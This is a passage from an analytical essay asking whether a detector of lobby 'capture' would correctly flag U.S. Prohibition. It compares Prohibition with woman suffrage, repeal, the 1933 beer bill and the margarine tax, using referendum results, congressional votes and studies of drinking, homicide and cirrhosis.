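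The legislatures of Ohio, Nebraska, Missouri, Iowa and West Virginia ratified the Nineteenth Amendment after their voters had rejected woman suffrage at the state level. A detector that flagged Prohibition because Missouri and California ratified it after their voters had rejected a state ban should therefore flag suffrage too.

The procedure indicator flags suffrage, though it did not flag Prohibition. In *The Story of the 1916 Referenda*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Catt discusses why that year's three campaigns failed, blaming foreign-born voters in South Dakota and citing allegations of 47 kinds of corruption in Iowa. The book also includes a complaint that most states did not let women watch the polls. Catt published it to argue for a federal amendment, which legislatures rather than voters would ratify. When opponents tried to force a popular vote on the amendment in Ohio, the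 Supreme Court stopped them, ruling on the same day and for the same reason as in the Prohibition case.

The obvious defence of the suffragists is that the electorate they were avoiding excluded, in most states, the people whose rights were at stake. If 45% of men favoured suffrage and equal numbers of men and women could have voted on it, a majority of all adults would have favoured it as long as more than 55% of women did. Such a majority is likely but not certain, because some women organised against suffrage.

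The choice of whose wishes to count greatly affects the detector's output. For Prohibition, a 0.5 chance of a gap between law and opinion and a 0.6 chance that a group caused it gave a capture probability of 0.3. For suffrage, a tester who counted only the wishes of people who could vote might choose the same two figures and also get 0.3. A tester who counted all adults might put the chance of a gap at 0.2 and keep the 0.6, for a capture probability of 0.12. A tester could have made this correction in 1920, since everyone then knew who had been unable to vote.

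Apart from that correction, the indicators don't usefully distinguish the two amendments. Tactics, silenced opposition, unequal voting weight and the mismatch between referendums and ratification flag both, while expected gains flag neither. Drafting and procedure do differ, but they make suffrage look like the more suspicious of the two. The results are similar partly because few amendments get through both Congress and the states without a determined national organisation behind them. Evidence of organised pressure is therefore almost useless as a sign of capture among successful amendments. It might be more useful for ordinary statutes, many of which pass without much of a campaign.

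### The campaign for repeal and who paid for it

Opponents of Prohibition founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918. According to Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware, the association argued that the federal government should not impose temperance and that the states should regulate alcohol. It claimed 750,000 members by 1926, according to a guide to its papers at PolyU Library.

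At that stage the Association's budget was still small compared with the League's. Time reported receipts of $275,545 in the first nine months of 1926. The largest donor was Edward Harkness, a railway director and heir to an oil fortune, who gave $7,500. Pierre and Irénée du Pont, of the chemical company, gave $5,000 each. A Republican senator later found that John J. Raskob, a financier, had contributed $64,500 in three years. If the Association's income had stayed at its 1926 rate, his contributions would have been about 6% of it, slightly more than the Rockefellers' share of the League's spending in 1918.

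Raskob also had political influence that no League donor could match. He sat on the Association's board, and in 1928 the Democratic presidential candidate, Al Smith, chose him to chair the party's national committee, as Kyvig recounts. The party's 1932 platform called for repeal. But Smith was already a well-known wet, so Raskob did not have to persuade the party's leaders to support it.

The backers had a financial motive, because they wanted liquor tax to replace income tax. Pierre du Pont claimed that taxing drink as heavily as Britain did would let the United States abolish income tax. In March 1932 the Association told Congress that its proposals would lift a new billion-dollar tax burden from the public. It is less clear how much this motive mattered. *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist*, which draws on du Pont's letters, traces his opposition to Prohibition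 mainly to a belief in limited government and treats the tax motive as significant but often exaggerated. Because the backers expected to profit and paid for the campaign, the expected-gains indicator still flags repeal, although it did not flag Prohibition.

Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929, and it eventually claimed more than a million members. Its size undermined the drys' claim to speak for women. Sabin also used the tax argument, saying that taxing light wine and beer could raise more than $300 million. In 1932 her group endorsed the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt for president over her own party's candidate because he supported repeal. The tactics indicator therefore flags repeal too.

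The lobby also influenced how the states would ratify repeal. Davis (2008), in *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions*, reports that a Senate committee first chose to send the amendment to the state legislatures, although both parties had promised conventions. The Association threatened to withdraw its support and also objected to a clause that would have let Congress regulate or ban saloons. The Senate switched to conventions and dropped the clause. A detector that flags cases where a lobby gets its way would flag this one, but conventions gave voters more say.

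### The 1933 votes

The House proposed Prohibition in 1917 by 282 votes to 128 and proposed its repeal in February 1933 by 289 to 121. The two majorities are almost the same size, so a system that treated congressional votes as a measure of public agreement would have found about equal support for opposite policies. (The Senate voted 63 to 23 for repeal.)

There is much better evidence of what voters thought about repeal. Supporters of ratifying by convention distrusted the legislatures, many of which still gave rural areas too many seats. One senator said the people had "seen themselves tricked by legislatures". Most states elected convention delegates whose position voters knew in advance, many of them statewide rather than by district. The conventions then followed the voters' decision, usually with little debate. According to Davis, more than 70% of the public vote favoured repeal.

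| State | Popular vote in 1933 |
|---|---|
| New York | 88% for repeal |
| New Jersey | 6.6 to 1 for repeal |
| Florida | 4 to 1 for repeal |
| Wisconsin | About 4 to 1 for repeal; all 15 delegates then voted for it |
| Michigan | About 3 to 1 for repeal, which elected 99 wet delegates and one dry |
| Indiana | 2 to 1 for repeal |
| Alabama and Arkansas | 3 to 2 for repeal |
| Tennessee | About 52% for repeal |
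| South Carolina | Against repeal by about 3,000 votes |
| North Carolina | Against repeal by about 100,000 votes |

South Carolina held the only convention that rejected the amendment, and North Carolina did not hold one. A few states never voted, including Kansas, which was very dry, so the national total probably overstates support a little. Some people who voted for repeal may not have wanted legal drink, since the amendment returned the choice to the states. Poelmans and Taylor (2022), in *Adjusting the Lights*, point out that about 18 million Americans still live in places that ban alcohol sales. But the amendment settled whether there should be a national ban, and the public clearly opposed one. The direct-votes and procedure indicators raise no flag.

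No one silenced the drys, who campaigned in churches and at public meetings until the last states voted. The League's leader blamed the defeats on "political coercion" by the Roosevelt administration, a common kind of complaint from the losing side of a large political fight.

### Breweries and the beer bill

Nine days after taking office in March 1933, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalise beer without waiting for repeal. The Eighteenth Amendment was still in force, but Congress could loosen the Volstead Act's definition of "intoxicating". The House voted 316 to 97 to allow beer with 3.2% alcohol by weight, or about 4% by volume, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 43 to 36.

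In *The politics of beer*, Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017) tested four explanations for these votes: members' ideology, their party, their voters' preferences and the interests of brewers and growers. They measured brewing interests by breweries per head in 1914 and 1932 and by beer output per head in 1914. They measured voters' preferences by Roosevelt's share of each state's vote in 1932 and the swing to the Democrats since 1928.

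Senators from states with more brewing were more likely to vote for the bill, whichever measure of brewing Poelmans and colleagues used. In the House, the number of breweries had a clear effect, but the amount of beer brewed did not. Being a Democrat raised a senator's chance of voting yes by roughly 25 to 43 percentage points. The measures of voter preference had either no clear effect or a negative one, and Poelmans and colleagues conclude that special interests and party drove the result. Barley and hop growing had no clear effect in either chamber, even though farmers stood to make a lot of money and barley prices nearly doubled in the month after the bill passed.

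This is weaker evidence of capture by brewers than it looks, because a state with many breweries in 1914 was usually a state where many people drank beer. Wisconsin had the most breweries per head, and its voters backed repeal by about four to one a few weeks later. Kansas had almost none, and its whole delegation voted no. The study therefore can't easily separate brewers' influence from their customers' opinions.

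The swing to the Democrats is also a poor measure of wet opinion, because their 1928 candidate, Smith, was a wet Catholic who did unusually badly among dry Protestants. A state that swung heavily back to the party in 1932 may be one where many voters had disliked a wet candidate. If so, the negative result could mean that members of Congress were listening to dry voters.

The repeal votes are a better comparison because they measured opinion on drink directly. In Arkansas, Delaware, Maine, New Mexico, Texas and Vermont, most members of Congress who voted on the beer bill opposed it, but all six states voted for repeal within six months. The reverse happened only in the two Carolinas, where most members voted for the bill and the public then voted against repeal. Some members opposed the bill because they thought it violated an amendment still in force, and a few of these delegations had only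 three members. Even so, the pattern suggests that Congress was somewhat drier than the public in early 1933, whereas capture by brewers would have made it wetter.

### Tax revenue as a cause of both amendments

Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the income tax made Prohibition affordable, and that repeal came when it did because the Depression cut incomes and Congress needed the liquor taxes back. In constant dollars, income-tax receipts fell 60%, from $2.41 billion in 1930 to $0.96 billion in 1933. After repeal, liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 9% in 1934 and 13% by 1936.

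They also argue that public dislike of a law is seldom enough to get rid of it. Several states kept laws against adultery that nobody enforced, because no organised group had a reason to seek their repeal. Congress could have pleased drinkers just by no longer paying for enforcement, but it could not openly tax liquor while the Constitution banned it. In 1934 a leader of the repeal campaign in the House said that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

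The revenue argument plausibly explains when repeal happened, but less plausibly why the country wanted it. Wisconsin's voters repealed their state's enforcement law by 350,337 to 196,402 in the spring of 1929, before the stock market crashed. The public also voted on repeal itself, and revenue could have persuaded voters as well as politicians. Unemployed workers who wanted brewing jobs and taxpayers who wanted relief were part of the public whose wishes count. Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that revenue was not the only force. They also note that people with net incomes of $20,000 or less got lower income-tax rates, while the du Ponts and other very rich backers did not get the lower rates they had hoped for.

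Their account of 1917 has a more serious problem. In 1914 the income tax brought in only $71 million, compared with $519 million from customs duties and liquor taxes. Yet that December 197 members of the House, a majority, voted for a prohibition amendment. The income tax can't explain those votes. At most it helps explain the 85 votes the drys gained by 1917, which the 1916 elections and the campaign against German-Americans could also explain. Congress also raised income taxes in 1917 to pay for the war, so it isn't obvious that it felt able to give up liquor revenue. With only one adoption and one repeal to compare, anything that rose before adoption and fell before repeal will seem to fit.

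If revenue did matter, the case that lobbies captured either law is weaker. Legislators who respond to the Treasury's finances may neglect the public, but that does not necessarily mean an outside group has turned the law in its favour.

### Did opinion change, or only its organisation?

Munger and Schaller used the Prohibition and repeal amendments as a natural experiment in interest-group influence. They treated each state as one observation and looked for the characteristics that predicted support. They measured support for Prohibition by votes in state legislatures and support for repeal by popular votes for convention delegates. They report that the results broadly support their thesis that interests organised differently in the two years, while citizens' preferences did not change wholesale.

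If more than 70% of voters opposed the national ban in 1933 and preferences had hardly changed since 1919, most people must have opposed it in 1919 too. It would then be close to certain that the law went against majority opinion, and the probability of capture in 1919 would roughly double, from 0.3 to about 0.6.

But comparing states is a poor way to show that overall opinion stayed the same. Suppose wet support in three states was 30%, 40% and 50% in 1919 and 60%, 70% and 80% in 1933. The order of the states and the differences between them would be the same, although opinion had moved by 30 points in each. The study also compares legislators' votes with the public's, so a change between the two years could come from a shift in public opinion or in how closely legislators followed it.

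The referendums suggest that opinion did change. Michigan, Florida, Arizona and Washington all voted for state bans between 1914 and 1918. In 1933 each supported repeal by about three to one or more, so the dry share fell from over half to about a quarter or less. Women gained the vote in Michigan and Florida between the two votes, but they could already vote in Arizona and Washington when those states chose prohibition. A state ban and a national one are different questions, and some drys may have stayed at home in 1933 because they expected to lose, but these factors are unlikely to explain a swing of 25 points or more. Munger and Schaller may be right that producers organised better in 1933, but their thesis about preferences shouldn't raise the estimate for 1919 by much.

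Schrad (2007), in *Constitutional Blemishes*, gives a rival account that depends less on lobbies. Institutions and habits of thought keep most policies stable, but a crisis can break this stability by drawing attention to an issue and changing what people think it is about. Politicians then copy one another to be on the winning side, and the rush leaves little time for debate. The First World War turned drinking into a question of patriotism and grain supplies, and the Depression later made it a question of jobs and taxes.

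Schrad traced attention and opinion by classifying 2,593 articles on alcohol policy listed in an index of American magazines from 1890 to 1950. The number about prohibition rose more than fivefold between 1910–1914 and 1915–1919, and only 4% to 13% of the articles from the later period were critical. By 1925 fewer than a third of articles were favourable. Congress held no committee hearings on the Eighteenth Amendment. The states ratified it in 395 days and repealed it in 288. Schrad points out that ten countries adopted national prohibition in this period, nine of them without the Anti-Saloon League leading the campaign.

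The magazines are uncertain evidence of what the public thought, especially during the war, when critics of Prohibition feared looking disloyal. A crisis also does not explain why Congress chose a complete ban. One alternative was the Swedish "Gothenburg system", in which a local trust ran the liquor shops and gave the profits to the public. The Committee of Fifty, a research group, had recommended something similar, but it had no organised following, and Schrad thinks this may be why its advice failed. The League had supporters and a proposal ready when the war came.

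Schrad's account is therefore a reason to give the League less credit, though not to dismiss its influence. If his account lowered the chance that an organised group caused any gap in 1919 from 0.6 to 0.4, the capture probability for the Eighteenth Amendment would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

### The three amendments compared

The table uses the earlier figure of 0.6 for all three amendments, so the differences in its last row come only from the evidence about public opinion.

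| | Prohibition (1919) | Woman suffrage (1920) | Repeal (1933) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Money | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Expected gains | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Drafting | Unclear | Flag | Unclear |
| Silenced opposition | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Direct votes | House unclear; ratification flag | Flag, from votes that mostly excluded women | No flag |
| Voting weight | Flag | Flag | Flag, mainly because Southern states still excluded most Black citizens |
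| Procedure | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Chance that opponents outnumbered supporters | 0.5 | 0.2 counting all adults; 0.5 counting only voters | 0.05 |
| Chance that a group caused any gap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Capture probability | 0.30 | 0.12 or 0.30 | 0.03 |

A detector that counted flags would rank suffrage as the most suspicious of the three. One that checked only whether a determined lobby had worked for the law would flag all three, including both Prohibition and its repeal.

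Flags on both a law and its reversal can be consistent. Public opinion may change, and a different minority may get its way each time. Or most people may want something in between. If 35% of the public wanted a complete ban, 30% wanted only light beer and 35% wanted no restrictions, each extreme would displease 65%. Ohio's votes in 1919 suggest that many people held intermediate views. However, repeal left each state free to choose a compromise, so it was not the opposite extreme.

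If opinion is stable and the only choice is between a law and its absence, a majority can't oppose both the law and its repeal. The probability of a gap for the law and the probability of a gap for its repeal must therefore add up to no more than 1. A detector that reports 0.6 for each is wrong, unless its designers can point to a change in opinion or a popular third option. They can run this check on any law that a country has passed and later reversed, without agreeing on which decision was right.

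Discounting both laws would also lose useful evidence. Suppose repeal, at full weight, should lower a system's estimate of support for a national ban from 50% to 25%. With a gap probability of 0.05, the estimate falls to about 26%. If the detector gave a gap probability of 0.6 because rich men had paid for the campaign, the estimate would fall only to 40%, although fewer than 30% of voters in 1933 chose to keep the ban.

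## Deciding whether repeal proves a flag correct

If a detector had flagged the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, many people would now call the flag correct, because the country repealed the amendment in 1933. But "correct" could be an answer to any of three questions:

- Capture: did an organised minority obtain a law that more people opposed than supported?
- Values at the time: did the law misstate what people valued when it passed?
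- Experience: would people reject the law after living under it?

If an interest group captured the law, then the law also didn't reflect what people wanted. But a law can fail to reflect what people wanted without being captured, because legislators can misjudge their voters without being influenced by a lobby. Repeal directly answers only the question about experience.

Even a law that most people want can misrepresent their values. Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, points out that some supporters of prohibition drank. They wanted to control other people's drinking but not their own, and cookbooks and etiquette manuals suggest that this was common among middle-class women. An AI system that read support for the ban as disapproval of all drinking would therefore give the magazine editor bad advice about the likeable hero who drinks, even if a large majority had sincerely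 wanted the ban.

### The argument from repeal

The argument has three premises:

1. The country repealed the law.
2. Repeal shows that the law never reflected public values.
3. If a law does not reflect public values, an organised group captured it.

If all three are true, a group captured the Eighteenth Amendment and the flag was correct.

The first premise is true of the national ban, but six states kept prohibition after repeal: Alabama, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma (García-Jimeno 2011, draft). All but Alabama and Kansas allowed beer.

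The second premise is much weaker, because of the word "never". Between 1919 and 1933 Americans could have changed their values, learned about the ban's effects, or responded to new circumstances such as the Depression. The electorate also changed as women gained the vote nationwide and younger people came of age. Earlier bans count against the premise too. Poelmans and Taylor describe states and localities enacting and repealing prohibition laws from the 1830s onwards. Maine had a statewide ban in the mid-nineteenth century, repealed it, and adopted another in 1884. The second ban suggests that the end of the first didn't prove Maine had never wanted prohibition.

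The third premise leaves out legislators' own convictions and the wartime pressure on opponents, either of which could have produced an unwanted law without the Anti-Saloon League.

A more modest argument is that repeal makes capture more likely without proving it, but this holds only if countries repeal captured laws more often than other laws. Suppose the probability of capture is 0.3, as before, and countries repeal 30% of captured laws and 20% of other laws within fifteen years. Repeal then raises the probability to 0.39. But a group strong enough to get a law passed may also be able to block its repeal. If countries repeal only 10% of captured laws and still repeal 20% of others, repeal lowers the probability to 0.18. Without evidence about these rates, a tester can't say whether repeal should raise or lower the estimate.

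### Voters who learn what a ban costs

The published version of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) explains how people could have sincerely supported Prohibition and later sincerely rejected it. In its model, city residents differ mainly in their moral views, meaning how much other people's drinking bothers them, and in their beliefs about what enforcing a ban does to crime. The model assumes that moral views pass unchanged from parent to child, while beliefs change as residents watch their city's homicide rate.

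Each year the residents vote on how much to spend on police, and the median voter's choice wins. The same officers fight crime and enforce the ban, so a city that dislikes the ban can't stop enforcing it without also weakening its protection against other crime. In the 2011 draft, the homicide rate under Prohibition (on a logarithmic scale) is

homicide = baseline + *A*(*e*) + θ × [*A*(0) − *A*(*e*)] + chance

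Here *A*(*e*) is the amount of drinking when the city enforces the ban at level *e*, and *A*(0) is the amount with no enforcement. The term in brackets is therefore the drinking that enforcement prevents. The number θ measures how much crime results from preventing it, for example through fights between bootleggers.

Suppose enforcement cuts drinking from 10 units to 6, so crime caused by drinking falls by 4. If θ is 1.37, the draft's average estimate of its true value, enforcement also adds 4 × 1.37, or about 5.5, to crime, which rises by 1.5 overall. If θ is −1.31, the draft's average estimate of what residents believed at the start, crime falls by a further 5.2, for a total fall of 9.2. Residents therefore expected a ban to reduce crime a great deal, but it increased crime.

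Residents start with a guess at θ and correct it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They give more weight to years of strict enforcement. If a city enforces nothing, *A*(*e*) equals *A*(0) and θ drops out of the equation, so residents can't learn from the homicide rate how much harm enforcement does.

### What the city records show

The draft fits this model to 66 cities in 31 states from 1911 to 1929, using homicide rates, arrests for drunkenness and police spending. Drunkenness arrests are a rough guide to how much people drank. In a wider group of 255 cities, they fell from about 18 per 1,000 residents to 7 as states went dry during the 1910s. They started rising in 1920, when the national ban took effect, and reached about 83% of their original level while it was still in force.

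Arrests might have fallen because the bans changed people's taste for alcohol, which would mean preferences were less stable than the model assumes. The *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* tests this using cities that were already dry when neighbouring states adopted bans. Arrests fell further in these cities, where the law had not changed but smuggling had become harder. This suggests that arrests fell because alcohol was scarcer rather than because people wanted it less, although the effect isn't clear in the 66 cities used for the main model.

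Homicide rose later than arrests fell. According to the draft, the increase peaked around the tenth year of a ban at 3.1 per 100,000, with a standard error of 2.7, so the average increase could easily be due to chance. The differences between cities are better evidence. García-Jimeno scored each city's "wetness" by its shares of Catholics, Lutherans, Jews and Orthodox Christians, of immigrants and Black residents, and of people aged 15 to 44. Homicide rose more in the wetter cities, where more people presumably wanted to buy illegal drink.

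According to published estimates, enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15%. The estimates also show that the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size as residents learned about the harms of Prohibition and cities adjusted their policing.

Votes on alcohol shifted strongly in the same period. The draft compares referendums held before Prohibition with votes held late in the period or at repeal. Its regional averages give more weight to larger cities.

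| Region | Wet share before Prohibition | Wet share late in Prohibition or at repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 52% | 72% |
| Northeast | 52% | 83% |
| South | 47% | 58% |
| West | 46% | 68% |

The "before" column fits the earlier judgement that opponents and supporters were about evenly matched in 1919. It probably understates wet opinion in the Northeast, since New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania held no referendum in the years before the national ban. Without weighting by population, the drys had majorities in about three-quarters of counties before Prohibition and in 35% afterwards.

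### How much of the change was learning

García-Jimeno does not say what percentage of the change in opinion was due to learning. His published paper reports that the model can account for the differences in opinion change between cities, which is weaker than showing that learning caused the change. In the draft, he also fits a version of the model in which beliefs stay fixed. That version does far worse, and a standard statistical test rejects it with a score of 1,164, when anything above 791 would have been enough. In both versions, though, moral views can change only when a city's religious make-up changes. The test therefore shows that something besides religious make-up was changing, but not whether it was beliefs or values.

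The small amount of estimated learning also doesn't fit this explanation well. By 1929 the average belief about θ had moved from −1.31 to −0.57, little more than a quarter of the way to 1.37. Residents of the average city would still have expected strict enforcement to reduce crime. García-Jimeno suggests that learning looks slow because the model lets people learn only from their own city, when they probably also read about Chicago. The arrest data also end in 1929, so the estimates don't cover the last years before repeal.

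Opinion shifted most in counties with a high wetness score. Nearly all counties above the median turned against Prohibition, while many below it became drier. Learning could explain this, because wetter places saw more of the violence. But wartime pressure had also silenced the most people in wetter places. German-Americans who kept quiet in 1918 and voted freely in 1933 would produce a large swing without having learned anything. Differences in turnout could do the same, as García-Jimeno acknowledges.

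Some of the retreat from Prohibition also came too early to be a response to what people learned about crime. New York repealed its state enforcement law in 1923, before homicide had peaked, and García-Jimeno attributes the repeal mainly to the views the state's large urban population already held.

Anesi and Bowen (2025) question the assumption of fixed moral views more directly in *The Political Economy of Morality Policies*. In their theory, people's worldviews respond to the policies they live under, sometimes so much that people deny a problem exists. A decade of speakeasies might have made drinking seem more acceptable, or a decade without saloons might have made people forget why they had hated saloons. In either case, values would have changed along with beliefs.

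Still, some people clearly turned against the ban while continuing to disapprove of drink. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had given the League so much money, still thought alcohol harmful, but he wrote that he had "slowly and reluctantly" concluded that drinking had increased, that the speakeasy had replaced the saloon, and that respect for the law had declined. Learning about the ban's effects probably explains a substantial part of the shift in opinion, but the evidence doesn't show that people's values stayed the same.

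### Sincere about ends, mistaken about means

A hypothetical voter shows what learning would mean for a system that reads values from law. She gives 2 points to closing the saloons and takes off 1 point for every 5% rise in homicides. She expects the ban to cut homicides by 5%, so it scores 2 + 1 = 3 and she supports it. Some years later she learns that the ban raised homicides by 15%. The score is now 2 − 3 = −1, so she votes for repeal even though her values have not changed.

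If most voters were like her, an AI system in 1919 should have treated the amendment as good evidence that many Americans wanted fewer saloons and less disorder, but poor evidence that a ban would deliver either. After repeal in 1933, it should have lowered its estimate of how well bans work, but it should not have concluded that Americans had stopped minding drunkenness.

If most of the public wanted the ban in January 1919, a flag was a false alarm, and a discounting rule would have made the system underestimate public support. Repeal in 1933 would then seem to prove the detector right, even though its flag had made the system less accurate about public opinion in 1919.

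The League complicates this account because it helped create the optimism. García-Jimeno argues that convinced drys were too few to pass Prohibition alone and needed the support of people who had no strong moral view but expected the ban to work well. He traces those expectations partly to some fairly successful state bans in the nineteenth century, but more to the campaigns of the League and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. If the campaigners believed their own claims, they were persuading people rather than deceiving them. In the draft, he estimates a correlation of −0.49 between disapproval of drinking and the expected effect of enforcement on crime, so people who disapproved more tended to be more optimistic. That fits wishful thinking better than deceit, although the estimate is for city residents, not the League's leaders.

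If the League's leaders knew that a ban would increase crime and told the public otherwise, that could count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, interpreted to cover interest groups. It would not count under the wider definition, because most people would still have wanted the law when it passed. Testing for this possibility requires evidence of what the leaders privately expected, which most of the pressure indicators don't provide.

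### The margarine tax

The federal tax on margarine is a clearer case of capture that also ended in repeal. Margarine reached the United States in the 1870s, and worried dairy farmers lobbied Congress to tax it (Lane 2022, *Stomping the Margarine*). President Grover Cleveland signed the Oleomargarine Act on 2 August 1886. The tax was two cents a pound, which Congress later raised to ten, according to CBS News. The National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015) adds that buyers also faced a $50 fine for knowingly buying margarine without the proper brand or stamp, or $100 if the maker hadn't paid the tax.

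The margarine tax had an unusually explicit purpose. Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal 1948* quotes William Price, a congressman from the dairy state of Wisconsin, who wanted a tax high enough to "utterly destroy the manufacture" of margarine. Carpenter and Moss ask for this kind of evidence of intent. A single industry campaigned for the law and expected to gain from it, while consumers paid more for food. Many drys, by contrast, expected no personal profit and thought they were helping drinkers.

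Supporters of the tax said they were stopping dishonest sellers from passing off margarine as butter, according to FEE's *The War on Margarine* (2002). FEE, a libertarian publisher, doubts that this was the real motive. The law itself gives a better reason for doubt, because it also required makers to brand and stamp their product. That requirement deals with the fraud, whereas a tax on honestly labelled margarine only makes it less competitive. The economic historian Dupré also uses interest-group theory to explain why American policy was so severe, and she finds that Canada's was stricter and lasted longer.

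The public opposed the tax by the time anyone polled it. In February 1948 Gallup found 69% in favour of repeal and 15% against. Even among people who used only butter, 58% favoured repeal. Farmers were split 39% to 37% in favour, but by the following January 54% of them supported repeal. These figures can't show what people thought in 1886, when margarine was new and many more Americans lived on farms. The case for capture, which is strong but not conclusive, rests on the record of how the law passed.

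The 1950 repeal of the margarine tax adds little to that case, because it came after the dairy industry had lost some of its allies. According to a history by the U.S. House of Representatives, margarine makers had begun to use more American crops. Midwestern members of Congress now represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers, so they no longer opposed margarine as a bloc. Wartime butter rationing had also gotten millions of people used to margarine. During the House debate, Cecil White of California called the matter "an economic fight" and said that neither side denied having strong lobbies.

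The federal margarine tax lasted about 64 years, more than four times as long as national Prohibition. If quick repeal were a sign of capture, Prohibition would look more captured than the tax, but the evidence from when the laws passed suggests the opposite. The dairy industry had a continuing reason to defend the tax, while many former supporters of Prohibition no longer saw a reason to keep it by 1933.

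### Four laws, repealed and unrepealed

Repeal seems to be a poor stand-in for capture, because there are plausible examples of captured laws that survived and uncaptured laws that were repealed.

| | Repealed | Not repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Probably captured | Federal margarine tax, 1886–1950 | California's rule on milk solids |
| Probably not captured | Washington State's prohibition law, which voters approved in 1914 | Nineteenth Amendment, woman suffrage |

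When the opinion column *got milk* appeared, California required dairies to add dehydrated milk to the milk they sold. The column says the rule began as a way to use up surplus milk and became a barrier to dairies from other states, where the law didn't require the extra solids. The evidence for capture is weaker here than for margarine, and a defender could say that Californians got more nutritious milk. But few consumers would notice such a rule, let alone campaign against it, so its survival shows very little about whether they wanted it.

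Washington's state ban is the most useful comparison with national Prohibition because it dealt with the same subject in the same decade, but voters, including women, adopted it directly. The drys campaigned hard, but they won a majority, so the result is not capture under the wider definition. Washington was not one of the six states that stayed dry after national repeal. Its voters had apparently wanted a ban and later changed their minds.

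An answer key based on repeal would get the margarine tax and woman suffrage right and the other two laws wrong. Four hand-picked laws can't show how often such a key fails, but they show that it can mark a false alarm as correct and a correct flag as a false alarm. The key's answers also change as laws are repealed. In 1940 the margarine tax was still in force, so the key would have marked a correct flag as a false alarm.

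The timing of repeal can also depend on events unrelated to how a law passed. García-Jimeno used his model to ask what would have happened if only wet residents had chosen each city's level of enforcement. Weaker policing would have made the homicide rate less informative, and the average city would have taken until 1929 to reach the beliefs it held by 1925. If only dry residents had chosen, beliefs would have been about two years ahead. If cities had begun with accurate beliefs, they would have enforced the ban much less and opinion would hardly have changed, so Prohibition might have lasted longer. The amendment's history up to 1919 and the correct verdict on capture could be the same in all these cases.

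### When a flag on Prohibition would be a hit

Whether a flag was correct depends on what was true on 16 January 1919 and on the evidence behind the flag. The table uses the wider definition of capture except where noted.

| Situation | Verdict on the flag |
|---|---|
| More people opposed the ban than supported it, an organised group caused the gap, and the flag rests on evidence of both | Hit |
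| The same facts, but the flag rests on knowledge of repeal, or on a rule that flags every law with a strong lobby | Right for the wrong reason |
| More people opposed the ban, but legislators' convictions or the war caused the gap | False alarm about capture, although giving the law less weight would improve the estimate of public wishes |
| More people supported the ban, then changed their minds after seeing its effects | False alarm, even though the country repealed the law |
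| More people supported the ban because the League knowingly deceived them about its effects | False alarm on the wider definition; possibly a hit on Carpenter and Moss's standard |

A correct flag raised for the wrong reason is little evidence that the detector will work on the next law. A tester could check whether a flag depends on hindsight by rewriting the evidence so that the amendment bans some other product, changing the names and dates, and running the detector again. If the capture probability drops sharply, the original flag probably depended more on what happened after 1919 than on how the amendment passed.

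## Weighing the moral verdicts on Prohibition

Many people would say that a detector should have flagged the Eighteenth Amendment simply because Prohibition was wrong. That is a verdict on what the law did. It combines factual claims, such as that the ban failed to reduce drinking or led to more murders, with value judgements, such as that a government shouldn't stop adults from buying beer even if some of them would live longer without it.

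Prohibition's effects are less settled than is often assumed. Criminology textbooks commonly state that it failed to lower drinking and increased murder, but according to *Prohibition, Alcohol, and Murder*, they cite little or no research. Economists have tested both claims, with mixed results, mainly because it is hard to separate Prohibition's effects from those of other changes at the time. Before the ban took effect in 1920, the country had fought a war and suffered an influenza epidemic, and 32 states had gone dry. A simple comparison of 1915 with 1925 would attribute the effects of all these events to national Prohibition.

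### Drinking and liver disease

Nobody recorded how much illegal alcohol Americans bought. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, which tend to rise and fall with drinking. They conclude that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years and was about the same immediately after repeal.

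Sales records suggest a bigger and longer-lasting fall. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, report that recorded consumption per person in 1934 was 37% of its 1910 peak. It reached 58% in 1939 and didn't pass the peak until the 1970s. These records omit bootleg alcohol, and the Depression had left people with less to spend. Consumption of cigarettes, which were legal, fell by about 15% per person between 1929 and 1933. Still, both sources contradict the claim that Prohibition made no difference to drinking.

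The death rate from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. Some writers have therefore credited the ban with cutting cirrhosis by half. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, object that the rate began falling in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919, the year before the ban.

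To find out whether the earlier state bans had caused this fall, they fitted an equation to each state's death rate:

cirrhosis this year = state's usual level + γ × state ban + ρ × cirrhosis last year + national effect for the year + chance

The national effect accounts for everything that affected the whole country in a given year, including the war, the influenza and national Prohibition. γ therefore measures only the effect of a state's own ban, which was close to zero. In the version covering the whole century, state bans lowered cirrhosis by less than 1% in the 1910s. Cirrhosis fell most steeply in states that had stayed wet, such as New York and Pennsylvania. Many state bans were also weak. Alabama's, for example, let a citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

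The national ban is harder to assess because it left no wet states for comparison. Dills and Miron replaced the national effect for each year with measures of Prohibition, alcohol taxes, income and the population's age, plus a term for 1917–1919 that absorbs the sudden drop in those years. They also included the British cirrhosis rate to allow for changing attitudes to drink in both countries, but Britain restricted drinking during the war too, so its rate is an imperfect control. They conclude that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%, though their individual estimates range from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase, with an average reduction of about 13%.

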